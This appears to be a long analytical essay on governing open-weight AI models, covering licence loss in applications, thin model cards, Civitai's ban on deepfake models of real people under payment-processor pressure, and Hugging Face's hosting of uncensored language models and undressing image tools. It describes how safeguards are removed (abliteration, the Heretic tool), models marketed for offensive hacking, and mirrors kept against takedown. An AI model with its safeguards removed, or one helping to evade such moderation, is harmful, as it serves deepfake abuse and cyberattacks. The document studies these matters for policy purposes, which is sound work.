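
Many more licence terms seem to get lost when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for code that loads popular Hugging Face models and found it in 136,375 repositories. They compared licences for 362,424 links between a model and a project, and in 35.5 percent the project's licence conflicted with the model's. Where the model had an AI-specific licence, only 0.4 percent of projects had one too. Projects kept copyleft licences more often, in 25.3 percent of cases, perhaps because programmers have had decades to get used to them.

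The 35.5 percent figure probably exaggerates the problem. A programmer can release her code under the MIT licence while the model stays on Hugging Face under its original terms, and her users may still see those terms when they download the model. Jewitt and colleagues count this as a conflict because they read AI licences as requiring every application to include the terms. Under two other sets of rules, which make little or no allowance for AI-specific licences, only 1.1 and 3.2 percent of links have conflicts. Even under the stricter rules, only about 5 percent of links have conflicts that don't involve an AI-specific licence. The result is good evidence that finished projects seldom include the terms, but weaker evidence that a third of projects break the law.

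Carelessness probably explains a lot of this. Permissive licences forbid no uses and mainly require people who share the work to keep the copyright notice and licence text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3.2 percent of models labelled with such licences included both. Where a model did include them, just 5.75 percent of the applications that used it kept the notice. Programmers who drop a condition this easy to meet are unlikely to be rebelling against it.

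### Model cards

A developer who never reads licences might still read the model card, the document that describes a model's uses, performance and limits. In GPT-4chan's model card, Kilcher warned frankly that the model would very likely produce racism and other abuse, and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits. The warning was accurate and may have put off someone looking for a harmless chatbot, but someone who wanted a hate-speech generator would have read it as a recommendation.

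Nearly all of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied had a model card, and 75.2 percent had sections on safety. But the warnings were often as general as "may generate harmful content", with no details of how anyone had tested the model or when its safeguards failed. The cards of popular models were no more thorough than those of obscure ones. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), an earlier analysis of 265 documents, also found many problems and use restrictions but few concrete ways to reduce the risks.

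Model cards also get shorter as people alter models. Laufer and colleagues found that an original model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and that about 30 percent of altered models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Chae and colleagues conclude that cards can inform people without binding them. They propose a standard safety card that would record which models a developer built on, where the resulting model's safety training came from and how it behaved in tests. They also propose standard use policies and licences written for open-weight models. These measures would help developers who can't currently tell what they are allowed to do, but they wouldn't make misuse easier to detect, and fine-tuners like Audnai, who advertise how seldom their models refuse, would willingly fill in the card.

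### Guidance for people who mean well

Supporters of norms and licences can accept most of these objections. Few people who download a model intend to hurt anyone, but many may not have thought about how it could cause harm. Widder and colleagues suggest that projects take a public stand against misuse, explain what it does to victims, and experiment with licences that restrict harmful uses. A clear rule can also help someone refuse a request. One professional deepfake maker they interviewed turned down pornographic commissions by telling clients the work might be illegal.

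The licence studies give this argument some support. The licence did not change in 85 percent of the pairs that Laufer and colleagues compared, so fine-tuners usually pass on the terms they receive. The GitHub figures are less encouraging, because developers cannot follow a restriction they never receive. Much of that loss looks repairable, since a tool that Jewitt, Li and colleagues built could suggest a licence compatible with the model's for 86.4 percent of the conflicts in applications. However, none of these studies observed what people did with the models, so they don't show whether people who kept a licence obeyed it or whether those who lost it did anything it forbids.

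The effect of guidance also depends on the kind of harm. If 90 percent of developers stop building careless medical chatbots on models whose licences forbid it, patients will probably receive much less bad advice. It makes much less difference if 90 percent of fine-tuners decline to publish a dangerous model, because everyone can download it from the others. Most people who had GPT-4chan on their computers probably never thought of sharing it, but Aspie96 shared it, and that was enough to keep it available.

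## Civitai and the payment processors: a ban on models of real people

Kilcher's critics controlled little that he needed. Payment processors, which handle card transactions for online businesses, have much more power over a website that sells things to its users. In 2025 they used that power on Civitai, a site where people, many under invented names, share AI models for making pictures. Civitai later deleted tens of thousands of models of real people, most of them women who had never dealt with the site.

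Civitai opened in 2022. In November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Its users mostly share LoRAs, small files that adjust a larger open-weight image model such as Stable Diffusion. Someone can train a LoRA on photographs of one person, and anyone who downloads it can then make new pictures of that person on their own computer.

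### Deepfake models before the ban

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. In a smaller, hand-labelled set of 2,083 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 percent depicted women. Some of the "celebrities" were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

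A separate count by Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, produced almost the same result. They used Civitai's own flag for models of real people and found 33,804 flagged LoRAs and similar add-ons in January 2025, about 15 percent of all such add-ons on the site.

Neither count measures how many people made sexual images with these models, because people do this on private computers. The tags give some indication. About 14.5 percent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2 percent were tagged "nude", which would have suggested a breach of Civitai's rules.

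Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Even so, a small group of users uploaded many of the models. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded a celebrity model, about half had shared only one, while a single user had shared 975.

### Rules against it, rewards for it

Civitai prohibited portraying real people "in any mature or suggestive context". But the rule covered the pictures on the site, not what a model could produce after someone downloaded it. A developer could follow the rule by advertising a model with pictures of the person clothed, and hint at the model's real purpose in the description. Hawkins and colleagues quote one developer who mentioned training a model of an adult performer on explicit images.

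The site rewarded popular work of any kind. Users could tip developers in Buzz, a virtual currency that cost a dollar per thousand. Wagner and Cetinic also describe a leaderboard for the creators of celebrity models. In October 2023 Civitai added "bounties", which let users offer Buzz for a custom model or image. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported soon afterwards that many early requests were for celebrities and influencers, and at least one was for a private person with no significant online presence.

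Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these paid requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They identified 323, or about one in fifteen, as requests for deepfakes, 289 of them of women. Only 24 of the deepfake requests were openly sexual. The others may have led to sexual images too, since most bounties asked for a LoRA, which the buyer could use however they liked.

Civitai's notice on requests involving real people said that only work-safe images were allowed and explained how the person depicted could get the request removed. It appeared on 86 percent of non-sexual deepfake requests but only 58 percent of sexual ones. In August 2024 Civitai banned all requests for real people. Some of these requests were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote up their study.

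Little money seems to have changed hands. Tips on all the celebrity models totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model, and the average bounty was five or six dollars. Some requesters also paid privately, so the true sums were higher, but most of these developers were probably working for fun or for standing among other users. A payment company could do little to such hobbyists, but it could do more to Civitai, which sold Buzz and memberships by card.

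### From the ultimatum to the ban

In a later account of the dispute, Civitai (2025) wrote that payment processors had told it that January to remove all NSFW content ("not safe for work", mostly sexual material) or lose the ability to take payments, and that better moderation would not have been enough. Civitai is the only source for this conversation. It did not name the companies, and it had some reason to make their demand sound unreasonable.

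The demand would have been very expensive to meet. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of images with some kind of mature rating rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024.

Civitai tried to give up less. In April 2025 it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Models of real people could stay on the site, but users could no longer earn money from them, and Civitai made them harder to find. Some users apparently expected further restrictions. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of image models that developers advertise for harmful uses, observed a sudden mass migration of such models to an archive site the day after the rules changed.

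These concessions did not satisfy the company that processed Civitai's card payments. On May 20, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would stop serving it that Friday. The processor stopped a day early, without warning. When some users asked why Civitai didn't then restore the old rules, it replied that processors specializing in riskier customers would not even open discussions without the new ones.

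On May 22, the day card payments stopped working, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) described this as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week. The ban also covered innocent pictures, such as fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford.

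Civitai had hoped to restore card payments within a month, but by October its main site still didn't accept cards. Gift cards and cryptocurrency kept the site running but were a poor substitute, and the number of people buying Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September.

On October 13 Civitai turned Civitai Green, previously a filtered view of the main site, into a separate service without sexual content, where users could pay by card. The main site kept its sexual content and continued without card payments. According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, in April 2026 the company made civitai.com the safe-for-work version and moved mature material to a second site. The second site accepts only cryptocurrency, according to a competitor's marketing page, Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026).

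The processors therefore never got what they had first asked for. Civitai still offers sexual content, but at a separate web address and without card payments. It gave up models of real people during the negotiations, perhaps because they were a much smaller part of the site than fictional sexual content.

### How much was due to the processors?

Civitai also gave legal reasons for the ban, citing the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that same week. Wagner and Cetinic note that the announcement was mainly about complying with regulation and did not acknowledge the ethical problem.

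Neither law seems to have required the ban, however. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a report to remove sexual images posted without the depicted person's consent, and that duty began only in May 2026. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, classify it as a law about distributing images, so it does not cover the models that produce them. They also read 63 state laws on the subject and found only five that explicitly target technology companies. The AI Act's main requirements for deepfakes concern labelling and disclosure.

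The timing also suggests that pressure from the processors led to the removal. Civitai's prospective payment partners required it to finish within days, while the law gave platforms a year. Civitai's handling of its August 2024 ban on deepfake requests suggests the same. It enforced that ban, which it had adopted before the January ultimatum, patchily, but deleted tens of thousands of models when its income was at stake.

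The laws probably mattered indirectly, since a new federal crime makes a merchant look riskier to a payment company. They may also have frightened individual developers, over whom the processors had no power. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that make these images, quotes a September 2025 comment on 4chan in which a user recommended a skilled maker of LoRAs who shared them only by torrent, a peer-to-peer method, "because he is American". He was apparently afraid enough to avoid hosting sites, but he kept sharing LoRAs.

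Press coverage also played a part, though it is hard to say how large. 404 Media credited its own reporting alongside the processors' pressure in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It had been writing about deepfakes on Civitai since at least November 2023, and bad publicity alone had not produced a ban in eighteen months. But someone has to tell payment companies what a merchant is hosting. Krebs gave McColo's network providers that kind of information, and 404 Media may have done the same for Civitai's processors. No public document shows what prompted the January ultimatum.

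### A tenth of the models on one site

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Wagner and Cetinic gave to a 404 Media reporter. He found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, as he reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025). Volunteers had organised the transfer on the chat service Discord, helped by the short period that Civitai gave uploaders before removing their work. They also had software for moving models in batches.

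The share on Hugging Face that July was about a tenth (5,000 of 50,000), though it could have been a little higher or lower because both numbers are minimums. A tenth is certainly too low as an estimate of how many models survived anywhere, because the reporter counted copies on only one site while hundreds of volunteers were still finding and uploading more, and many other copies were on private disks. The celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had been downloaded an average of 433 times each, and Civitai could not delete the downloaded copies.

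A count of models also understates how much use survived. The hundred most popular celebrity models made up only 0.3 percent of the total in Hawkins and colleagues' data but accounted for almost 10 percent of the downloads. The volunteers probably saved popular models first, in which case the tenth they had saved by July would have met much more than a tenth of the demand.

But the re-uploaded models were harder to find. On Hugging Face they had names like "LORA" or "Test model", and their pages did not mention whom they depicted, so searching the site for an actress's name would not have found them. To find a model, a user had to know about a separate website built by the archivists and look up the model's old name or address there. That website showed sample pictures and linked to the copies.

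This probably put off people who would have tried a deepfake model after coming across one on Civitai. It would not have delayed anyone who belonged to the Discord group or was willing to ask around. The generic names also hid the models from Hugging Face's moderators and from any woman who searched the site for a model of herself. On Civitai she could at least have found the page and asked for its removal.

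Hugging Face had previously hosted far fewer such models than Civitai. In December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found 197 among its more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another open-weight image model, compared with 1,884 on Civitai. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions in July. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that the company was slow to act on the re-uploaded models, leaving some up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

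Other sites that users might have moved to were adding restrictions at the same time. Tensor.Art, a similar site for making images and sharing models, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of real celebrities and also blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The spammers who lost McColo could rent a server from any of its competitors, but a site that sells to the public has fewer alternatives because the same few card companies also serve the site's competitors.

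### What lasted into 2026

The rule against models of real people has spread among the large hosts. Wang and colleagues compared the policies of seven sites that share image models, including Civitai, Hugging Face and Tensor.Art, and all seven restricted deepfakes of real people. The eighth site in their study, the archive that many models had moved to in April 2025, published no content policy. It mostly links to copies stored elsewhere.

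As of May 2026, Wang and colleagues had identified 23,947 models advertised for harmful uses across the eight sites. Only 935 were for deepfakes of real people, whereas Civitai alone had hosted more than 33,000 models of real people in early 2025. This suggests that such models have become much rarer in public view, though the counts are not comparable because Wang and colleagues searched for a short list of keywords and kept only models with an openly stated harmful purpose. They would have missed a file called "Test model", and probably one named only after the woman it depicts.

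They also found that 12 percent of the harmful models were still accessible after their original hosts had banned them. This is the share of the models they found that had survived a ban, not the share of banned models that survived, so it does not confirm the previous year's figure of a tenth. It excludes models that disappeared completely.

Deletion seems to have achieved less among people determined to make these images. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected six weeks of posts from a 4chan board where users request sexual deepfakes. The fine-tuned models that users shared there mostly depicted female celebrities, and Cui and colleagues found them difficult to remove permanently from the internet.

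*It Takes a Forum* reports that 4chan users shared more models and other resources in July and August 2025, two months after Civitai's announcement, and treats this as a possible sign that the ban moved some of the activity there. The increase was brief. Another plausible cause is the arrival of users from MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users. It had closed permanently in early May after losing data when a "critical service provider", which it did not name, withdrew its service.

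Cui and colleagues found that 56 percent of the sexual deepfakes on the board depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5 percent in earlier research. Part of the difference comes from where the researchers looked, since MrDeepFakes had allowed only celebrities as targets. But newer tools can also undress or animate a person from a single photograph, so their users don't need a LoRA of that person. A ban on models of named people can make deepfakes of a well-known actress somewhat less convenient, but it does very little to protect a student whose classmate has her picture and a general-purpose video model.

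Developers have also found ways to be paid elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe a group of 668 harmful models, spread across three sites, whose pages advertised a service that made models to order and had completed 914 commissions. Civitai's payment processor could stop people from buying Buzz with a card, but not from following a link to another shop.

### Are payment companies censors?

404 Media called payment processors "the ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily publish online. Civitai's managers agreed, and complained that risk departments were holding creativity hostage. Their complaint has merit, even though Civitai had tolerated deepfakes for so long. As far as the public record shows, the processors, which are unelected, never published their demands or offered Civitai a hearing, and the users whose work disappeared had no way to appeal.

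They also covered a lot of lawful material. By Civitai's account, the original demand applied to all sexual content, including drawings of imaginary people. The eventual ban removed harmless portraits and film fan art. 404 Media noticed two models of Vladimir Putin among those that volunteers re-uploaded, which people might well have wanted for satire.

Supporters of the processors' role can point out that public officials asked for something similar. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies about sellers of sexual deepfakes and the tools for making them. Ding and colleagues report that the attorneys general wanted the companies to look for these sellers and refuse them service. The women depicted had few other remedies. They were not Civitai's customers, so they had no business to withdraw, and the federal law did not cover the models.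 Civitai had left most of the models up despite its stated belief in everyone's "right to their own likeness".

This is a good defence of refusing to serve someone who sells sexual deepfakes, but it does not justify demanding the removal of every drawing of a naked fictional character, which the attorneys general had not asked for. The breadth of that demand may also have made it less effective. Civitai could have complied with a narrow rule and kept accepting card payments. The broad rule would have removed most of its content, so Civitai found it worthwhile to build a business that didn't need card payments. In October 2025 it announced plans for software that would let thousands of communities run their own versions of the site, so that no payment processor or government could shut them all down. If that works, the next campaign against deepfake models will have no single company to pressure.

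A consent check would narrow the ban. When Civitai announced the ban, it said it was working with partners on a consent standard, which might allow models of people who had agreed to be depicted. This would not help satirists, because subjects such as Putin are unlikely to consent. The check would also need better evidence than the uploader's word. Ghosh and colleagues found four requests in which the poster claimed that the person to be depicted was himself or his wife. In one, the poster said the woman was his wife only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request, and nobody could check with her.

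## Hugging Face and models with their safeguards removed

When Civitai deleted its models of real people, volunteers moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. Civitai's payment processor could cut off the company's income but had no control over any particular model. Hugging Face stores the files, decides how to rank them in search results, and can suspend the people who upload them. It can therefore pressure pseudonymous fine-tuners such as Audnai, whom regulators may be unable to identify, though so far it has used that power sparingly.

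### Why one host matters

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, who share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Few people would come across a model on a private website, but on Hugging Face visitors can search for models, see how many people have downloaded or liked each one, and follow their makers. The site also ranks models by what Laufer and colleagues describe as a trending score, so an upload that attracts attention can get more of it without advertising.

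The company also runs models for people who lack the hardware or skill to run them. A "Space" is a page on the site where anyone can try a model in a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that there were 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces than over weights, because copies of deleted weights stay in use. If it deletes a Space, the page stops working for everyone at once, though its maker may be able to rebuild it elsewhere.

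The chip maker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale had not gone through by early December, and Nvidia still hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Its concern is competition, and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and to users of rival chips.

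His announcement does not discuss altered models. Nvidia earns money when people buy hardware to run open-weight models, and Huang co-wrote a public letter supporting them, so he may have little interest in stricter moderation. But Nvidia also has far more business to lose than Hugging Face in any dispute with a government.

### A policy against models "designed to" attack

Hugging Face's rules, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that the maker of a model without safeguards didn't necessarily design it for such purposes. A model that refuses nothing will help with a cyberattack if someone asks, but it will also help with harmless tasks such as homework.

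One could read the clause on malicious code more broadly, to cover any model that will write a virus. That reading would also cover many ordinary models whose safeguards a determined user can bypass with prompts, and Hugging Face evidently doesn't apply the clause this way.

GitHub, where programmers share code, has a similar problem with tools for making fake images and other media. According to *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub considers the whole project, including how its makers configure and market it and what support they give users. Under this test, a model advertised for breaking into computers could fail even if the same weights passed with a more neutral description. Makers would probably switch to more neutral descriptions, as ransomware gangs did when they started recruiting "pentesters" (security testers).

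Hugging Face could also act under its existing policy, which lets it moderate other kinds of content as the technology changes. ConductAtlas records that the policy calls consent "a core value" in such decisions, and Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* applies consent to how people's identities are represented. Consent works fairly well as a test for sexual images, because a particular person either agreed or did not. It is much less useful for a language model that will write malware, because nobody knows who the victims will be until someone attacks them.

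The removal of Audnai's model in October fits a narrow reading of the rules, since the model's name included the words "for offensive cyber". The altered GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face left up had almost the same name, but without those words. Wording doesn't fully explain the removal, though, because Stokel-Walker found that other makers were still advertising models for offensive hacking. The makers of one GLM-5.3 version said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

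Outside complaints may explain some of the pattern. In July 2025 journalists sent Hugging Face links to sexual deepfake models, mostly re-uploaded from Civitai. Hugging Face removed only some of them and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A company spokeswoman had asked the journalists to report any such content they knew of. If Hugging Face relies heavily on reports, it will hear about a deepfake of a famous actress sooner than about a language model used in attacks that victims cannot trace to it.

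### How many altered models are there?

The 6,500 models that Stokel-Walker reports for July 2026 carried tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". More than a year earlier, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, had already found 11,598 models, but it used a wider definition. Its earliest examples include GPT-J, which Kilcher used to make GPT-4chan and which never had safeguards to remove.

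People had downloaded those 11,598 models about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 times each. The typical model must have had far fewer downloads, because even the tenth most popular had more than 2.5 million. One person can download the same file repeatedly, so these figures don't show how many people use such models.

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for words suggesting that a model's safeguards had been removed, went through the accounts of known makers of such models, and had GPT-5 sort 17,727 candidates. The company found 3,471 altered models from January 2024 to March 2026, not counting 8,164 compressed copies. Compression makes a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer but usually lowers its quality somewhat.

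Removing a model's safeguards once required some understanding of how the model works inside. In late 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates the job. New originals then rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of makers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. Heretic accounted for just over half of the new originals in early 2026, so the number made by other methods seems to have grown too.

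### What earns a pseudonymous maker a good name

Most makers don't seem to be building a reputation, since 61 percent of those whom 10a Labs identified had published only one altered model. Those with a following tend to specialise. The account huihui-ai mostly alters Chinese models, and other users have made about 1,800 compressed copies of its 192 originals, or more than nine each, compared with an average of 2.4. Another maker altered models from 72 families in 79 days. The busiest copier, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users.

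Hugging Face accounts that publish models with their safeguards removed seem to attract users by being quick and useful, much as Silk Road's sellers attracted buyers by delivering what they promised. A low refusal rate also helps. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of such models, and reports that it refuses only 2.2 percent of requests. A reputation for removing safeguards can therefore lead to paid work.

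Hugging Face tries to keep these reputations accurate. Its policy forbids offering people rewards for likes, according to ConductAtlas. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says a partner company scans models for malicious code and users can see the results before downloading. Both measures enforce partner-protecting norms. The scan can warn users that a file may infect their computers, but it isn't meant to identify models that would help them infect other people's computers.

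In the October removal, Audnai lost one page and its likes and download count. Audnai kept the account and updated another model in November. If this were the whole penalty, even certain detection would deter very little under the merchant example's condition for honesty. A maker would lose more if its account were suspended, because a new one starts with no followers. But the maker could announce the new account to old users somewhere else, and people who only want a working file may not care who uploaded it.

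### The AI Forensics audit

In the summer of 2026, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined how easily people could use Hugging Face's Spaces to make sexual images of someone without their consent. The site already had a fairly clear rule against this, so the audit tested how well Hugging Face enforced it. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the investigation's three parts.

They first looked for safeguards in the Spaces' code. On June 25 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each, and used the language model GLM-5.2 to read the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3 percent checked the finished picture for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or the photograph. The method could miss safeguards trained into the model itself, since these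 do not appear in a Space's code.

In the second part of their study, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that the site ranked highest. They gave each model a picture of a clothed woman, which they had generated with AI to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine undressed her in response to one plain six-word request. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that mainstream tools such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests. Nine is a small sample, but these were the tools a visitor was most likely to see first.

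AI Forensics then put up its own image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests for a week to find out what people wanted from such tools. The Spaces gave every user an error message and never produced an image. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, which they sorted with an AI model, checking some of the results by hand. About 73 percent were sexual. Of these, 83 percent were to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7 percent involved a minor. Only 3.6 percent of the requests were for recognisable people, so a rule that protected only celebrities would have missed nearly all the targets.

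Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. But the true share could also be lower. Someone who reworded a request after the error message would have been counted more than once, and the researchers could not correct for this because they recorded nothing that identified users, to protect their privacy. People with ordinary pictures to edit can use mainstream tools, so people Gemini has turned away may be overrepresented on Hugging Face. Even if the true share were half of 73 percent, stopping these requests would still be one of the main jobs of anyone moderating such a Space.

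### Pressure from governments

Two days after the audit came out, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. She asked for answers by August 20 on how the company reviewed tools before they became public, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one. The company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools but said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole site, and Hassan asked whether it had tried.

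On August 5 AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make such images. Its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that the prototype had already found Spaces on Hugging Face that could. Hugging Face could regularly test the most popular image editors this way and switch off those that fail, without reading any user's requests. That makes the company's claim less important but does not refute it, because testing a Space now and then is much easier than filtering everything people do with it. A maker could also change a Space after it passes the test.

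Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police service for reporting illegal content and the media regulator (Loupia, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, 2026). The European Union had already approved a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers must now build adequate safeguards into an image tool before they put it on the European market (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

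The law covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. This clearly includes a company that sells an undressing app. The law applies less clearly to Hugging Face when a pseudonymous user has built the tool and Hugging Face supplies the web page and the computer that runs it. But a regulator can identify and fine Hugging Face, so the company has a reason to assume that the law applies. The law gives it no similar reason to remove altered language models that write malware.

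### Copies made before any removal

A model's users can prepare for its removal by making copies. Some groups did this systematically in 2026 by setting up file-sharing mirrors, in which members keep models on their own computers and pass them to one another. Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, examined the public catalogue of one such group. At the end of November, the catalogue held 33 items, 23 of them models with their safeguards removed. Members earn credit for sharing files, and they earn the most for a model with only one copy left.

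All 30 of the Hugging Face pages these files came from were still online on December 1, and none restricted access, so Hugging Face had not forced these models onto other sites. The members were copying the models in case Hugging Face removed them, and a later removal would not stop those copies from circulating.

The mirror's operators, whom the site does not name, approve each model before listing it. The files must match the original exactly, come from a public Hugging Face page and carry one of three licences. The site also warns members about files that could run harmful code on their computers. These measures protect members from one another, as escrow does in a drug market, but none of the rules that Park describes concern harm a model might do to anyone else.

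The catalogue has 33 items, which only members can easily download, while Hugging Face has thousands of altered models. The catalogue's largest item is 84.5 gigabytes, and GLM-5.3 would need about 160 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression. Volunteers could share a file of that size, but each copy would take up a lot of disk space, so mirrors will probably preserve small models more reliably than the most capable ones.

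Copies within Hugging Face and on similar sites matter more at present. 10a Labs argues that deleting one original achieves little because compressed copies survive under other accounts and on other services, such as Ollama, which people use to run models on their own computers. But by its own count, three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies, so a host could remove a large share of them by dealing with very few people. One of the three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. It isn't clear who removed the account or whether others have replaced its copies.

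### Should a host carry these models at all?

Weidmann, who calls safety training "censorship", says that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". Many of the people who want such a model have good reasons. A company may hire someone to break into its network and find the weaknesses before criminals do. That person's questions look like a criminal's, so a model that refuses both can't help the person the company hired. Researchers also need altered models to measure what a system can do without its safeguards, and a public copy lets others check their results.

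10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used uncensored language models. It judged 25 percent to be explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, meaning they could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. The ambiguous group includes many general chatbots and programs for processing documents. The sample includes only published code, and criminals have good reason to keep theirs private, so harmful use could be more common than it is in this sample.

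Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. Heretic has reduced that difference for small models by making their safeguards easier to remove. The difference is still large for a model like GLM-5.3, which needs about 640 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, far more than a home computer has.

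There is some evidence that convenience affects how many people use altered models. The number of new GitHub projects built on them rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before Heretic came out, at about the time Ollama was becoming easier to use, and 43 percent of the projects mention Ollama in their documentation. Dolphin, a family of altered models that Ollama offers by default and installs with a single command, powers 30 percent of them. Programmers were starting more AI projects of every kind in those years, so Ollama may explain only part of the increase. But Dolphin's popularity suggests that many people use whatever is easiest to get, and a host can make altered models harder to get.

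Andrew Arditi helped discover the method behind abliteration. In 2024, he and his colleagues showed that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. He told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about hosting the resulting models.

His hesitation is reasonable, because the answer depends a lot on the model. About 41 percent of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found have between three and eight billion parameters. People can alter and run models of that size at home, so deleting them would inconvenience researchers and hobbyists without doing much to stop criminals. The case for restriction is stronger for altered versions of the most capable models, such as GLM-5.3, which wrote some working browser exploits in Anthropic's tests. Restricting models based on what they can do would affect far fewer people than restricting every model labeled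 "uncensored".

### Restrictions short of removal

Hugging Face has used milder measures for years. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a button for reporting content, responsible-use licences, and a "Not For All Audiences" tag that warns visitors about violent or sexual material. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that only 16.5 percent of uncensored models carry the tag and treats this as a measure of the company's moderation. But uploaders can add the tag themselves, so the figure partly reflects their labelling.

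The site can also require people to accept conditions before they download a model, as it briefly did with GPT-4chan. Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3 version has such a gate. If visitors only have to click "agree", it will stop hardly anyone, although it may record which accounts downloaded the file. A gate that asked for evidence of a research or security job would exclude many more people. But anyone who got through could share a copy, and a criminal with enough hardware could download and alter the original GLM-5.3.

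Hugging Face could also rank altered models lower in its search results or leave them out of the trending list. The maker would lose part of the audience that makes the site attractive, but people with a direct link could still get the file. Demotion should work best on people who are merely curious. It would have made a difference in the AI Forensics audit, where seven of the nine image editors the site ranked highest would undress a woman. It would do little about users who arrive from Ollama or a private chat group, and the Civitai volunteers showed that a separate website can index files with meaningless names.

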